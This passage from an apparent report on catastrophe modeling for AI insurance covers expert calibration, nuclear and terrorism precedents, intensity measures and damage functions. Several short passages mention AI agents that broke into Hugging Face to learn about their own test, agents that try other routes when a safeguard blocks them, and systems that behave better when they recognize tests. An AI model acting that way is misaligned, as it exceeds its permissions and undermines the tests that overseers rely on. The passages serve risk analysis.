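where n is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell into each interval, p is the share that should have, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly. The modeler multiplies it by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff.

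Here are two invented experts with 20 questions each:

| Expert | Answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 80% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 20% |

Expert B gives narrower ranges than expert A, but six of the 20 true answers fall outside B's ranges when only two should. If A estimates a 10% chance that the catastrophe rate exceeds 0.05 a year and B estimates a 40% chance, giving A 80% of the weight and B 20% produces a combined estimate of 16%, compared with 25% for a simple average.

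The method rewards people who recognize the limits of their knowledge, which seems right for this problem. But the test questions have to be about ordinary events, and being good at forecasting outages may not make someone good at forecasting catastrophes. Subject experts can also be poorly calibrated. In the biological-risk forecast, AI passed the virology test years before most participants expected. Insurance professionals may have a different bias, toward overestimating how well their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of surveyed Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the gap at most suggests such a bias.

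Insurance prices are another form of expert judgment, backed by money. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, insurers indicated that they might charge leading AI developers 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year for up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. If half of that price is expected loss and every claim uses the whole limit, the implied claim rate is 3% to 5% a year. By comparison, typical cyber cover costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. The AI price includes an unknown extra charge for uncertainty, which *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) links to the winner's curse, in which the insurer who most underestimates a risk tends to offer the lowest price and win the business.

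### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear insurance is an encouraging example. Trout and colleagues describe its pricing as "remarkably accurate" from at least the 1970s, despite very little data. Their evidence, given in a footnote, is that insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this to be the right order of magnitude. The estimate in a government report of the time was once in 20,000.

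The government figure matches the one in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which used fault trees and event trees. American reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years when a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, according to *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, an online essay about the report. The chance of at least one accident in that time was 71% at the insurers' rate and 2.5% at the government's.

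This favors the insurers, but one accident can't show that they were accurate. At 95% confidence, a single event in 500 reactor-years is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. Minarick and Kukielka's near-miss estimate is better support, since it drew on many incidents and also came out at one in a few hundred. Even so, the evidence supports "the right order of magnitude" better than "remarkably accurate", and an insurer whose rate was wrong by a factor of three could lose a lot of money.

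The footnote appears to cite *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, which judges pricing partly by whether insurers made a profit and kept offering cover. Nuclear insurance meets both criteria. But American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, so its profit could also have come from charging too much.

Nuclear insurers also didn't have to price the whole loss, because their cover was capped. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, private insurers had $140 million of cover available, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. An insurer can set a reasonable price for capped cover from a rough accident rate and the size of the cap, but for unlimited cover it might have no finite average loss on which to base a price. Hofert and Wüthrich (2012), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, found that losses from accidents between 1952 and 2011 fit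 a distribution with an infinite mean, which rules out unlimited cover.

The blogger aashishreddy argues that nuclear insurers could build risk models because reactor designs were fairly stable, physics limited the ways they could fail, and past incidents helped calibrate the models. Frontier AI lacks much of this. Trout and colleagues partly agree, since they think AI changes too fast for models based on past claims. They recommend using test results instead, and note that developers can learn from each generation of agents in about eight months, compared with about 50 years for nuclear plants.

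Developers can learn about ordinary failures quickly, because thousands of firms use agents and a developer can run one 10,000 times before release, which no one could do with a reactor. If none of those runs fails and the tests resemble real use, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 per run, so a million uses could still produce 300 failures. Experience accumulates much more slowly for a failure that hits all of a provider's customers at once, because thousands of firms using the same model count as a single trial. Three large providers with a new generation every eight months give only two provider-years of experience per generation. If no such failure occurs in that time, the upper bound is 1.5 failures per provider per year, compared with 1 in 167 per reactor per year after 500 reactor-years without a failure.

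The nuclear case suggests that people who understand a machine can sometimes estimate its accident rate to within a factor of ten before many accidents have happened. It gives little reason to expect the same precision for provider-wide AI failures. A rough estimate may still be worth having, because *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* finds that insurers price recognized risks fairly well even when their models are very uncertain, and suffer most from risks they hadn't considered at all, such as business interruption losses from COVID-19.

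### Carrying the uncertainty through

These methods give a modeler a wide range of plausible rates, which shouldn't be reduced to one number. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe the range. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a ÷ b. If events arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and the modeler then observes k events in T years, the updated distribution is also a gamma, with parameters a + k and b + T.

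Suppose the experts' weighted view fits a gamma distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 10, which has a mean of 0.05 catastrophes a year. After four years without a catastrophe, b rises to 14 and the mean falls to 0.036. If use has doubled every year, the clean record lowers the estimate less, because the four years contained only 15/16 of the use expected next year. In that case b rises to about 10.9, and the mean for next year is 0.046.

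The computer draws a rate at random from the distribution, simulates the period with that rate, and repeats this many thousands of times. For steady use, with a = 0.5 and b = 14, 90% of the drawn rates lie between about 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 7 a year. The average of 0.036 is more than twice the median of 0.016 because a few very high rates raise the average.

Fixing the rate at 0.036 would give the same average annual loss but understate the chance of multiple catastrophes. The chance of three or more in ten years is 0.6% with the fixed rate and 2.7% with the distribution. Gomes recommends the negative binomial, which is the distribution of counts when the rate follows a gamma distribution, for AI subscription data that vary more than they would at a constant rate. In a catastrophe model, the extra variation comes from uncertainty about the rate, even if the events are independent.

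Insurers often hold capital against the 1-in-100-year loss. With the fixed rate of 0.036, the catastrophe would clearly count toward that loss, but with the distribution there is only about a 60% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 100. The need to hold the capital is therefore much less certain than it appears from the fixed rate alone.

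## Hazards that respond to defenses

A rate estimated from past events reflects the defenses in place at the time. This hardly matters for hurricanes, which form just as often whether or not people strengthen their roofs. For AI, a rate can go out of date for three reasons. Attackers may switch to a weaker target when someone protects the one they had in mind. An AI system may behave differently in real use than it did in tests. And a newly released model can change what attackers and defenders everywhere can do.

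Insurers had to start modeling target switching after September 11, 2001, and terrorism modelers argued for much of the next decade about how to do it.

### An attacker with two targets

Suppose an attacker can carry out only one attack and chooses the target with the larger expected damage, which is the chance of success times the loss. An attack on target A has a 50% chance of success and would cause a $10 million loss, while an attack on target B has a 40% chance and would cause an $8 million loss. The attacker prefers A, but switches to B if A's owner buys security that halves the chance of success there.

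| | Expected damage at A | Expected damage at B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $5 million | $3.2 million | $5 million |
| After, if the attacker stays with A | $2.5 million | $3.2 million | $2.5 million |
| After, if the attacker moves to B | $2.5 million | $3.2 million | $3.2 million |

The true saving is $1.8 million, because the attacker switches from A to B. A model with a fixed attack rate for each target leaves out this switch and predicts a saving of $2.5 million. Cutting the chance of success at A to 32% would have saved just as much as the larger cut, because A and B would then be equally attractive to the attacker. To reduce the loss further, the defender has to protect both targets.

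Switching also moves losses between insurers. The expected loss for an insurer that covers only B rises from zero to $3.2 million, although nothing at B has changed. The expected loss for A's insurer falls from $5 million to zero. Assuming a fixed rate therefore overstates how much the security reduces total losses and understates how much it reduces losses for the firm that paid for it.

Protecting A can even increase the total expected loss. Suppose B is a hospital, where a successful attack is worth $8 million to a criminal gang but causes $20 million in losses, including harm to patients. The gang still moves to B after A improves its security, and the expected loss rises from $5 million to $8 million.

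These results depend on attackers having to choose between targets. If the original attacker had the resources to attack both, the expected loss would be $8.2 million before the new security and $5.7 million after it, so the new security would save the full $2.5 million. By letting attackers hit more targets with the same resources, AI could reduce switching while increasing total losses.

### How terrorism modelers handled choice

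Early in 2002, John Major of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argued that insurers should model terrorists' choices. "Storms will not change course after you build a seawall", he said in Insurance Journal's *New Report Addresses Challenge of Modeling Terrorism Risk* (2002), whereas terrorists respond to a country's defenses. In *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk* (2002), he proposed borrowing from wartime operations research, including game theory, the mathematics of situations where each side's best move depends on what the other does. He thought even a very simple model could be useful to insurers, provided they had access to people who understood terrorism.

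Gordon Woo, a mathematician at the modeling firm Risk Management Solutions (RMS), took a similar approach. He writes in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (2002) that before the September 11 attacks, insurers let supply and demand set the price of terrorism cover, surveyed the security of individual sites and limited how much they could lose in any one attack. In PropertyCasualty360's *Al Qaida What Will Their Next Target Be* (2002), Woo compared al-Qaeda's activity to water seeking the path of least resistance, flowing toward the weapons and targets with the lowest technical, logistical and security barriers. The model that RMS launched in September 2002 weighed this tendency against al-Qaeda's desire for the most effective attack, as Woo explains in Insurance Journal's *RMS Unveils Game Theory-Based Terrorism Risk Model* (2002).

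Using a model of this kind, RMS found that more than 75% of expected annual US terrorism losses came from the areas around high-profile targets in five cities. That result depends heavily on what the modelers assumed terrorists want, so it isn't evidence for that assumption. Game theory is also much more useful for predicting where an attack would fall than how many attacks there will be. Guy Carpenter (2014) still saw considerable uncertainty in the frequencies twelve years later. It described how an insurer can avoid using frequencies, either by adding up its exposure around likely targets or by calculating the loss from a few chosen attacks.

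### The argument over fixed probabilities

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security finished an assessment of the terrorism risk from 28 biological agents. It used an event tree in which experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions, such as which pathogen to use and which target to attack, much as engineers assign a probability to a valve failing.

A committee of the US National Research Council criticized the assessment in a 2008 review. Its main objection was that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee also found mathematical errors and disease models more detailed than the data could support. It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department fixed these problems.

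In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five committee members used September 11 to illustrate the main objection. They argued that experts using the department's method would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to aircraft as the weapon, and that multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. This is a little unfair, since any single plot is unlikely in advance and a proper assessment adds up the risk from thousands of them. But the example does show the danger of treating the two choices as independent. If each had a probability of 1 in 100, the combination would be assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000. It is far more likely than that if attackers choose a target because aircraft can destroy it.

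The committee proposed three replacements, which the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes. One is a decision tree in which the terrorist picks the most damaging option at each choice. Another uses game theory with random consequences. The third has three stages: the defender invests, the attacker observes the investment and chooses an attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is available. In symbols, the defender looks for

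min over d of [max over a of (min over m of L(d, a, m))]

where d is the defense, a is the attack, m is the emergency response and L is the expected loss. The two-target example is a simpler version without the last stage. The approach is cautious, because it assumes that the attacker wants exactly what the defender fears most. In the hospital case, it would have told the defender to protect B first, since an attack there had the larger expected loss from the start.

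Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the older method in 2010. They regarded expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk, calculated as

risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × consequences

They argued that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, whether it concerns terrorists or storms.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with counterexamples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking makes it wrong by choosing the third attack, because the defender has probably prepared for the top two and the bottom two probably wouldn't work. Another attacker might trust the ranking and choose the top attack, in which case a random ranking would predict the attack just as well. An insurer that published security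 ratings of its customers could run into either problem.

Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve everything. In another of their examples, which they suggest could represent two ports, an attack has a 60% chance of success at one port and a 30% chance at the other. A successful attack kills a million people at an undefended port, 100,000 at a heavily defended one, and 200,000 at either port if the defender splits the budget. On these numbers, the attacker will choose the 60% port, so the defender should spend everything there.

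But if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on the 60% port would work, there is a 40% chance that it wouldn't and that they try the other port instead. Defending only the 60% port then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Ezell and colleagues have a point here, even though the example is meant to refute them. The error comes from leaving the attacker's research out of the model. A defender who knows about that research can estimate attack probabilities of 60% and 40%, and an ordinary expected-value calculation then recommends splitting the budget. The National Research Council committee also thought that probability theory was adequate for the job.

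Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have, and that a single counterexample disproves a general claim. That is true, but a counterexample can't show how large the error is in a real assessment.

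A fixed rate may be good enough for an insurer to price next year's policies if attackers and defenses stay roughly as they are. But it is a poor guide to which protections to require, or what discount to give for them, because those decisions change the rate.

### What carries over to AI

Criminals who use AI choose targets much as terrorists do, and their motives may be easier to model because money is easier to measure than political effect. Another example from Brown and Cox is especially relevant to them. It has two types of attack, called X and Y here, and these invented success rates:

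| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Elite and ordinary attackers both succeed about twice as often with Y as with X. Y looks hard only because ordinary attackers make nearly all the attempts with it, so a defender who sees only the bottom row will think X is the bigger weakness. Strengthening defenses against X would push elite attackers toward Y, where they succeed even more often.

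AI could cause the same problem even if no attackers switched. If it raised ordinary attackers' success rates to those of elite attackers, successful X attacks would increase from 505 to 550, and successful Y attacks from 110 to about 919. A modeler with only the combined figures would have no reason to expect such different AI loadings for the two. Claims data should therefore record an attacker's apparent skill wherever investigators can judge it.

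Like a terrorist, an AI agent that exceeds its instructions may try another route when a safeguard blocks the first. But causing damage is usually not its goal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information about their own test. Modelers who assume that such an agent will choose the target where it would do the most damage would overstate the loss. They would do better to ask which routes would help the agent complete its task.

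Repeated attempts matter more for agents than for terrorists. The event tree for the faulty hospital update gave each safeguard one chance to fail, but an agent may make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The catalog should therefore use the chance of failure per task instead of per attempt.

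Floods at data centers and accidental defects in updates do not respond to defenses. Better defenses reduce the loss from these events without increasing losses elsewhere, and a fixed event rate is adequate for modeling them until the technology changes.

### Behavior that depends on circumstances

Test results are one of the few sources of data on rare AI failures. But 10,000 runs without a failure give the earlier bound of 3 failures in 10,000 only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 90% of the runs contain a sign that they are tests, and the system behaves better whenever that sign is present. Only the other 1,000 runs provide evidence about real use, so the bound rises to 3 in 1,000. If every run contains the sign, the tests give no bound on failures in real use.

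Training that rewards good results on test-like tasks could produce the difference even without any intention to deceive. A modeler rarely knows how many runs were recognizable as tests, so it makes sense to calculate the bound for several values of that number and see how much the modeled losses change.

A system's failure rate can also change because customers use it differently. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 supervised tasks and once in 1,000 unsupervised ones. If 1% of its tasks are unsupervised, the overall rate is about 2 in 100,000. If customers come to trust it and leave 20% of tasks unsupervised, the rate rises about tenfold, to 21 in 100,000, even though the agent hasn't changed. If the model stores a separate rate for each kind of use, the modeler can update the mix without estimating the rates again.

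### When one release changes many rates

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Trout and colleagues describe it as able to find and exploit, without human help, zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in every major operating system and browser. According to Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), Anthropic considered a full public release too risky and restricted access to a small group of large technology firms. The article also mentions reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but the number is uncertain because the article is an opinion piece and doesn't name the reports. It also doesn't say how many of the flaws firms have fixed.

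In the port example, the probability of each attack depended on what the attacker could find out in advance. A model like Mythos could have the same effect on hacking by showing attackers, before they attack, which flaws they can use. Attack rates could therefore change on the day criminals get such a model, even if no firm has changed its software.

Defenders can use the same ability to search their own software. Insurance Journal's article argues that organizations can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, and that insurers depend on the time between a risk appearing and the losses arriving. Early access for defenders lengthens that time. Suppose the firms with access find 3,000 serious flaws and fix 500 a month. If criminals get a comparable model after two months, 2,000 flaws are still open. That falls to 1,000 after four months and zero after six. A fix protects only the customers who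 install it, so the real backlog would shrink more slowly.

Releasing such a model could therefore raise the rate of attacks at first and eventually push it below its starting level, once the old flaws are gone. A permanent AI loading on a cyber model would not account for the later fall.

Developers can lower the hazard by restricting a model, as Anthropic did, or by pausing training or withdrawing a model already on sale. The effect may be modest if only one company acts. Suppose three developers each contribute an expected 0.1 serious incidents a year. If one of them stops all training and use of its models for three months, the year's total falls from 0.3 to 0.275. If customers move half of that company's work to its competitors during the pause, it falls only to about 0.29. Pausing training alone would do less, because models already in use would keep running. Withdrawing a model also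 doesn't remove copies that customers have downloaded.

Withdrawing an AI model can also cause losses, because all its users lose the service at once, as happened with Fable 5. The catastrophe model should record both a lower rate of misuse and a separate loss for the firms that depended on the product.

Pauses are also more likely after a bad incident. Similarly, the National Research Council committee thought that a first terrorist attack would change every assumption and number in the bioterrorism assessment, and recommended removing the part that simulated repeated attacks. An insurer can't simply leave out repeated catastrophes, because it needs the year's total loss. Its simulation could instead switch to a second set of rates after the first catastrophe, with some chance of a pause and some chance of copycat attacks.

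### Putting responses into the simulation

A modeler can deal with capability jumps by making each rate conditional on a scenario:

λᵢ = Σₛ P(s) × λᵢ(s)

where s is a capability scenario, P(s) is its probability and λᵢ(s) is the rate of event i in that scenario. Suppose there is a 30% chance that criminals will have a model that finds unknown flaws next year. Major cyber events have a rate of 0.25 a year if they do and 0.05 if they don't. The yearly chance of at least one event is then 22% with the criminal access and 5% without it, for a weighted average of about 10%. An insurer should see all three numbers, because the average will be wrong whichever scenario comes true. The computer should draw one scenario for each simulated year and use it for every event, since a new capability would raise many rates together.

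Each scenario needs a definition that lets people check whether it has happened, such as "a model that finds unknown flaws in major browsers is available for anyone to download." "AI becomes dangerous" is too vague to check. When a scenario happens, the modeler sets its probability to 1 and reruns the catastrophe model.

Target switching needs a rule that works for thousands of firms. A common choice in economics is

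share of attacks on target j = exp(k × Uⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(k × U)

where Uⱼ is the attacker's expected gain from target j, the sum covers all the targets, and k controls how strongly attackers favor the better ones. With k at zero they choose at random, and with a very large k they always choose the best. For the two original targets, with gains equal to the expected losses in millions of dollars, the results are:

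| k | Attacks on A before | Attacks on A after | Expected loss before | Expected loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | $4.10 million | $2.85 million |
| 1 | 86% | 33% | $4.74 million | $2.97 million |
| Very large | 100% | 0% | $5.00 million | $3.20 million |

Insurance claims could help set k by showing how much attacks shifted to other targets after a group of firms adopted a new protection. The rule only divides attacks among targets, so the total number must still come from the frequency estimate.

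Every rate should also have an expiry date. If a rate doubles every D months and the insurer can tolerate it being too low by a factor of f, the rate lasts

D × log₂(f)

months. For a rate that doubles every year and a tolerance of f = 1.25, this comes to just under four months. Some events should end a rate's life early, including a release that moves the world into another capability scenario, the withdrawal of a major model, or a catastrophe in the catalog.

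Most insurance policies last a year, so many will still be in force when the rates used to price them expire. If the rate doubles steadily over the year, its average is 1 ÷ ln(2), or about 1.44, times its starting value. An insurer that bases the premium on the first day's rate will therefore collect only about 69% of what it needs to cover expected losses. It can charge for the expected increase, sell shorter policies, or reserve the right to change the terms when a rate expires.

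## Measuring intensity and turning it into damage

An annual rate measures how often a faulty update or a break-in happens, but the cost of each event depends on its intensity at each firm and on the damage function. Storm modelers can use peak gust as their measure of intensity because engineers have long compared gusts with damage to buildings. AI has no established equivalent, so a modeler has to devise a measure for each kind of event and needs a way to tell good measures from bad ones.

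### What earthquake engineers look for

Engineers can describe the shaking at a building by its peak acceleration, its peak velocity or several more complicated numbers. Luco and Cornell (2007), in *Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions*, compared some of the alternatives on two criteria. A measure is efficient if a building responds in much the same way to all shaking with the same value of that measure. It is sufficient if, once engineers know that value, other facts about the earthquake, such as its magnitude and distance, don't improve their prediction of the building's response.

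Luco and Cornell ran models of three buildings through sets of recorded earthquakes and used linear regression to see how well each measure predicted the sideways movement of the floors. To apply the same test to damage, a modeler could fit

ln(damage) = a + b × ln(I) + error

The smaller the typical error, the more efficient the measure. If the errors rise or fall with the earthquake's magnitude, the measure isn't sufficient.

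Efficiency matters a lot when claims are scarce. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of claims, so a measure with half the scatter needs only a quarter as many to reach the same precision.

Bradley, Dhakal and colleagues list two more requirements in *Prediction of Spatially Distributed Seismic Demands in Specific Structures*. The first is predictability. Engineers must be able to calculate the measure for an earthquake that hasn't happened, or they can't work out how often each level of shaking will occur. The second is robustness to scaling, which means that a weak recording multiplied up to a higher intensity has the same effect as a recording that was strong to begin with. A modeler who stretches the three-day Hugging Face intrusion to 21 days makes a similar assumption, that the stretched intrusion has the same effect as one that actually lasted 21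 days.

Bradley and colleagues tested five intensity measures on a model of a ten-story concrete office building. Peak acceleration was the best predictor of how violently the floors shook, but the worst predictor of how far the lower floors shifted relative to each other. No single measure was sufficient for every kind of movement on every floor. If one office building needs more than one measure, a modeler shouldn't expect a single number to work for every AI event.

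### A measure for each kind of event

| Kind of event | Intensity at one firm | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Time without the service × share of work affected | Days of lost work |
| Wrong outputs | Extra error rate × decisions made before detection | Extra wrong decisions |
| Exploitable flaw | Systems attackers can reach × delay before patching | System-days |
| Uncontained agent | Value it can change per hour × hours uncontained | Dollars within reach |
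| Pathogen | Infections per 1,000 people | Infections |

Insurers already pay claims based on the length of an outage, and epidemic modelers routinely count infections. The other three measures are new proposals that nobody has tested on claims, and so is multiplying an outage's length by the share of work affected.

Amazon's cloud outage of October 20, 2025 shows why an outage's length alone isn't a sufficient measure of intensity. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) divides it into two phases. For the first 2 hours and 36 minutes, most customers in Amazon's Northern Virginia region lost core services, but it was night in the United States. For another 7.5 hours, firms had trouble adding computing capacity. This hurt transportation, trading and logistics companies, whose demand rises in the morning, more than firms with fixed capacity.

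A better measure adds up the work lost in each hour:

I = Σₕ wₕ × sₕ

where wₕ is the share of a normal day's work that falls in hour h, and sₕ is the share of that work the outage would stop if the firm had no fallback. Suppose two firms each do 2% of their daily work during the first phase and lose all of it. One also does half its daily work during the second phase and loses a tenth of that. Its intensity is 0.07 days and the other firm's is 0.02, although both went through the same ten hours.

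Insurance that pays automatically for measured downtime offers a way to test how efficient downtime is as an intensity measure. Parametrix sells such policies, and those for the Northern Virginia region typically start paying after at least three hours of downtime, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage could cost US businesses up to £560m*. Assa calls the mismatch between an index's payout and the actual loss "basis risk". The test would compare payouts with actual losses for a few hundred customers.

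For wrong outputs, suppose an update raises the error rate by 0.5 percentage points at a hospital that makes 400 dosing decisions a day, and staff notice after ten days. The intensity is 0.005 × 400 × 10 = 20 extra wrong doses. The modeler can calculate this for a simulated event because the catalog records detection time. But 20 wrong doses of insulin are far more dangerous than 20 wrong doses of a vitamin, so the count is an efficient measure only within one type of decision.

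The measure for exploitable flaws should count only the time after attackers can use the flaw. Suppose a firm has 200 systems that attackers can reach and leaves them all unpatched for five days, or 1,000 system-days. If attackers need a month to work out how to use the flaw, none of that delay is dangerous. If AI cuts their preparation to six hours, 950 of the 1,000 system-days are dangerous. Even with this correction, the measure leaves out how far an intruder could get from the first system, which may matter more than the number of ways in.

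The measure for agents is the weakest of the five. Suppose an agent can pay out $300,000 an hour without approval and runs out of control for four hours, which puts $1.2 million within its reach. It might do all the damage in the first minute, in which case the duration would not affect the loss. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also had no permission to be there, so their intensity would have been zero if calculated from the access their developer had given them. The simulated event therefore has to specify what access the agent gains. Until there are enough claims to show that duration matters, the value within reach at any one time may be the better measure.

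The number of infections should predict deaths reasonably well if the modeler knows people's ages, although the same number will kill more people if the infections come all at once and hospitals fill up. It is a poor predictor of lost income, because lockdowns and travel restrictions cause most of the damage in the Lloyd's pandemic scenario. The model needs a separate measure for lost income, such as days under restrictions.

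### Benchmark scores and risk levels

An earthquake has one magnitude, but the shaking differs from building to building. An AI model's benchmark score is like the magnitude, and so is the risk level a developer assigns to its own model, for example because the model is good at hacking. Both describe the source of the hazard. They are the same for a bank that is attacked a hundred times and a bakery that is never attacked, so they can't explain why one firm lost more than the other.

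Scores are still useful in the event catalog, where they can help set how often attacks occur and how many firms they reach, as in SaferAI's hacking models. If a modeler also used the scores to raise the intensity at each firm, the model could count the same capability twice.

Even the duration of an event can differ between the source and the firm. CrowdStrike quickly withdrew the faulty update it released in July 2024, but Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024) reports that flight disruptions lasted several days.

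### A damage function for outages

Suppose a firm loses d days of work. A simple damage function is

D = 1 − exp(−d ÷ τ)

where D is the share of exposed value lost and τ controls how quickly losses build up. The values of τ here are invented: 7.2 days for firms without a tested fallback and 47.5 days for firms with one.

| Work lost | No tested fallback | Tested fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13% | 2% |
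| 5 days | 50% | 10% |
| 20 days | 94% | 34% |

A modeler can estimate τ by asking experts what share a firm would lose in five days. If the answer is D₅, then τ = −5 ÷ ln(1 − D₅). Answers of 50% and 10% give the two values above.

The modeler must define what these percentages are shares of. Suppose the exposed value is a week's income, $10 million, assuming that a firm wins back some of the delayed business and eventually finds another way to work. One day without a fallback then costs $1.3 million, or about nine-tenths of a day's income, which is plausible. The exposed value should be the whole firm's income, because the intensity already accounts for the share of work affected. Using only the income that depends on AI would apply that share twice.

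The formula makes the first day the most expensive, but many firms can catch up after a short interruption and get into trouble only when stocks or patience run out. A more flexible version is

D = 1 − exp(−(d ÷ τ)^k)

With k = 2 and the five-day loss still at 50%, a one-day outage causes a loss of 2.7% instead of 13%. Short outages are much more common than long ones, so the choice of k could have a large effect on the average annual loss.

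When a policy has a deductible, it matters how much losses vary among firms hit at the same intensity. Suppose that after one day without a fallback, nine firms in ten lose 8% ($0.8 million) and the tenth loses 58% ($5.8 million). The average loss is 13%, or $1.3 million. With a deductible of $2 million, a model that used only the average would predict no payments, but the insurer would pay $3.8 million to one firm in ten, an average of $380,000 per firm.

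### Fallbacks, second providers and human approval

A fallback that nobody has tried may not work. Suppose it has a 60% chance of working in a five-day outage, and the damage is 10% if it works and 50% if it fails. The expected damage is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%. The modeler should average the damage rather than the two values of τ, because applying the formula to the average τ would give only 15%.

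A second provider is easier to represent as a reduction in intensity. If a firm can switch all its work in half a day, it loses only half a day to a five-day outage, and the damage falls from 50% to 6.7%. This assumes that the second provider is still running and has capacity for everyone who switches at once.

Human approval can reduce the harm from wrong outputs, but not from an outage. If pharmacists catch 80% of the 20 wrong doses, four reach patients. Reviewers who approve hundreds of outputs a day may catch a much smaller share. The modeler must also check that the event's rate doesn't already include the effect of the pharmacists' review. In the earlier event tree, hospital staff had a 30% chance of failing to notice the faulty update within a day, and that chance depends partly on how many wrong doses they catch.

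Martin Eling found that unsupervised systems have more than twice the rate of physical harm, a result that Homeland Security News Wire calls a descriptive pattern. The finding draws on an OECD database of incident and hazard reports, so the rate is presumably the share of reports that involve physical harm. If so, it doesn't measure harm per system or per hour of use.

The difference could arise even if oversight had no effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of incidents with vehicles and other machines involve physical harm, compared with 2% of incidents with office software, whether or not anyone is supervising. If machines account for half of the unsupervised incidents and a fifth of the supervised ones, and office software accounts for the rest, the shares with physical harm are 21% and 9.6%. The unsupervised rate is more than twice as high only because more of those incidents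 involve machines. An insurer that halved its damage function for supervised systems would be giving a discount for oversight that did not reduce harm.

The true effect could also be larger than it appears in the raw comparison, if firms supervise their most dangerous systems most closely. A firm could measure the effect by requiring approval for a random half of an agent's tasks and comparing the losses between the two halves. It would have to run this experiment on work where mistakes do little harm, so the result might not apply in settings such as hospitals.

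### Damage from lawsuits

Verisk has developed vulnerability functions for liability catastrophes, such as the litigation over opioids and the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS. The method simulates court verdicts, identifies which companies are liable and calculates what share each pays. It uses company size and market share where a storm model would use construction type. Verisk assumes that plaintiffs prefer to sue large companies, which are visible and seem able to pay, and that courts assign those companies a larger share of the damages. Verisk says that evidence supports both assumptions but presents none in its announcement. It planned to add the functions to Arium, its liability platform, in early 2026.

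Suppose a court awards $1 billion against an industry of three companies with 60%, 30% and 10% of its revenue. If the court divides the award in proportion to revenue, they pay $600 million, $300 million and $100 million. If the plaintiffs don't sue the smallest company, the other two pay about $667 million and $333 million. With a 50% chance of each outcome, the smallest company's average loss is $50 million, but it will pay either nothing or $100 million. Verisk's functions describe both the average loss and this kind of spread.

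The method suits an AI event in which a court rules against an industry-wide practice, such as training on copyrighted books. Insurers know their customers' revenues, so they could apply it now. It suits harm from wrong outputs less well. Dividing damages by company size is reasonable when nobody can tell whose product hurt whom, but an AI company's logs may record which system gave the bad advice. If the smallest of the three companies had supplied 70% of that advice, it might owe $700 million. Verisk also draws on the outcomes of past litigation, and courts have decided few AI cases. For AI claims, the number of harmful outputs and the authority a firm gave its system should count for more than its revenue.

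### Two real outages

CrowdStrike's update supplied 21 input fields to software that expected 20, according to Actuarial Review, and Windows computers around the world crashed. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) found that the crash disrupted 124 of the 499 Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, and estimated their direct losses at $5.4 billion. These losses were lost revenue and extra expenses, and healthcare companies bore $1.94 billion of them, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The average loss per company was $44 million, with industry averages ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Losses also varied within an industry. Delta's chief executive put his airline's loss at about $500 million.

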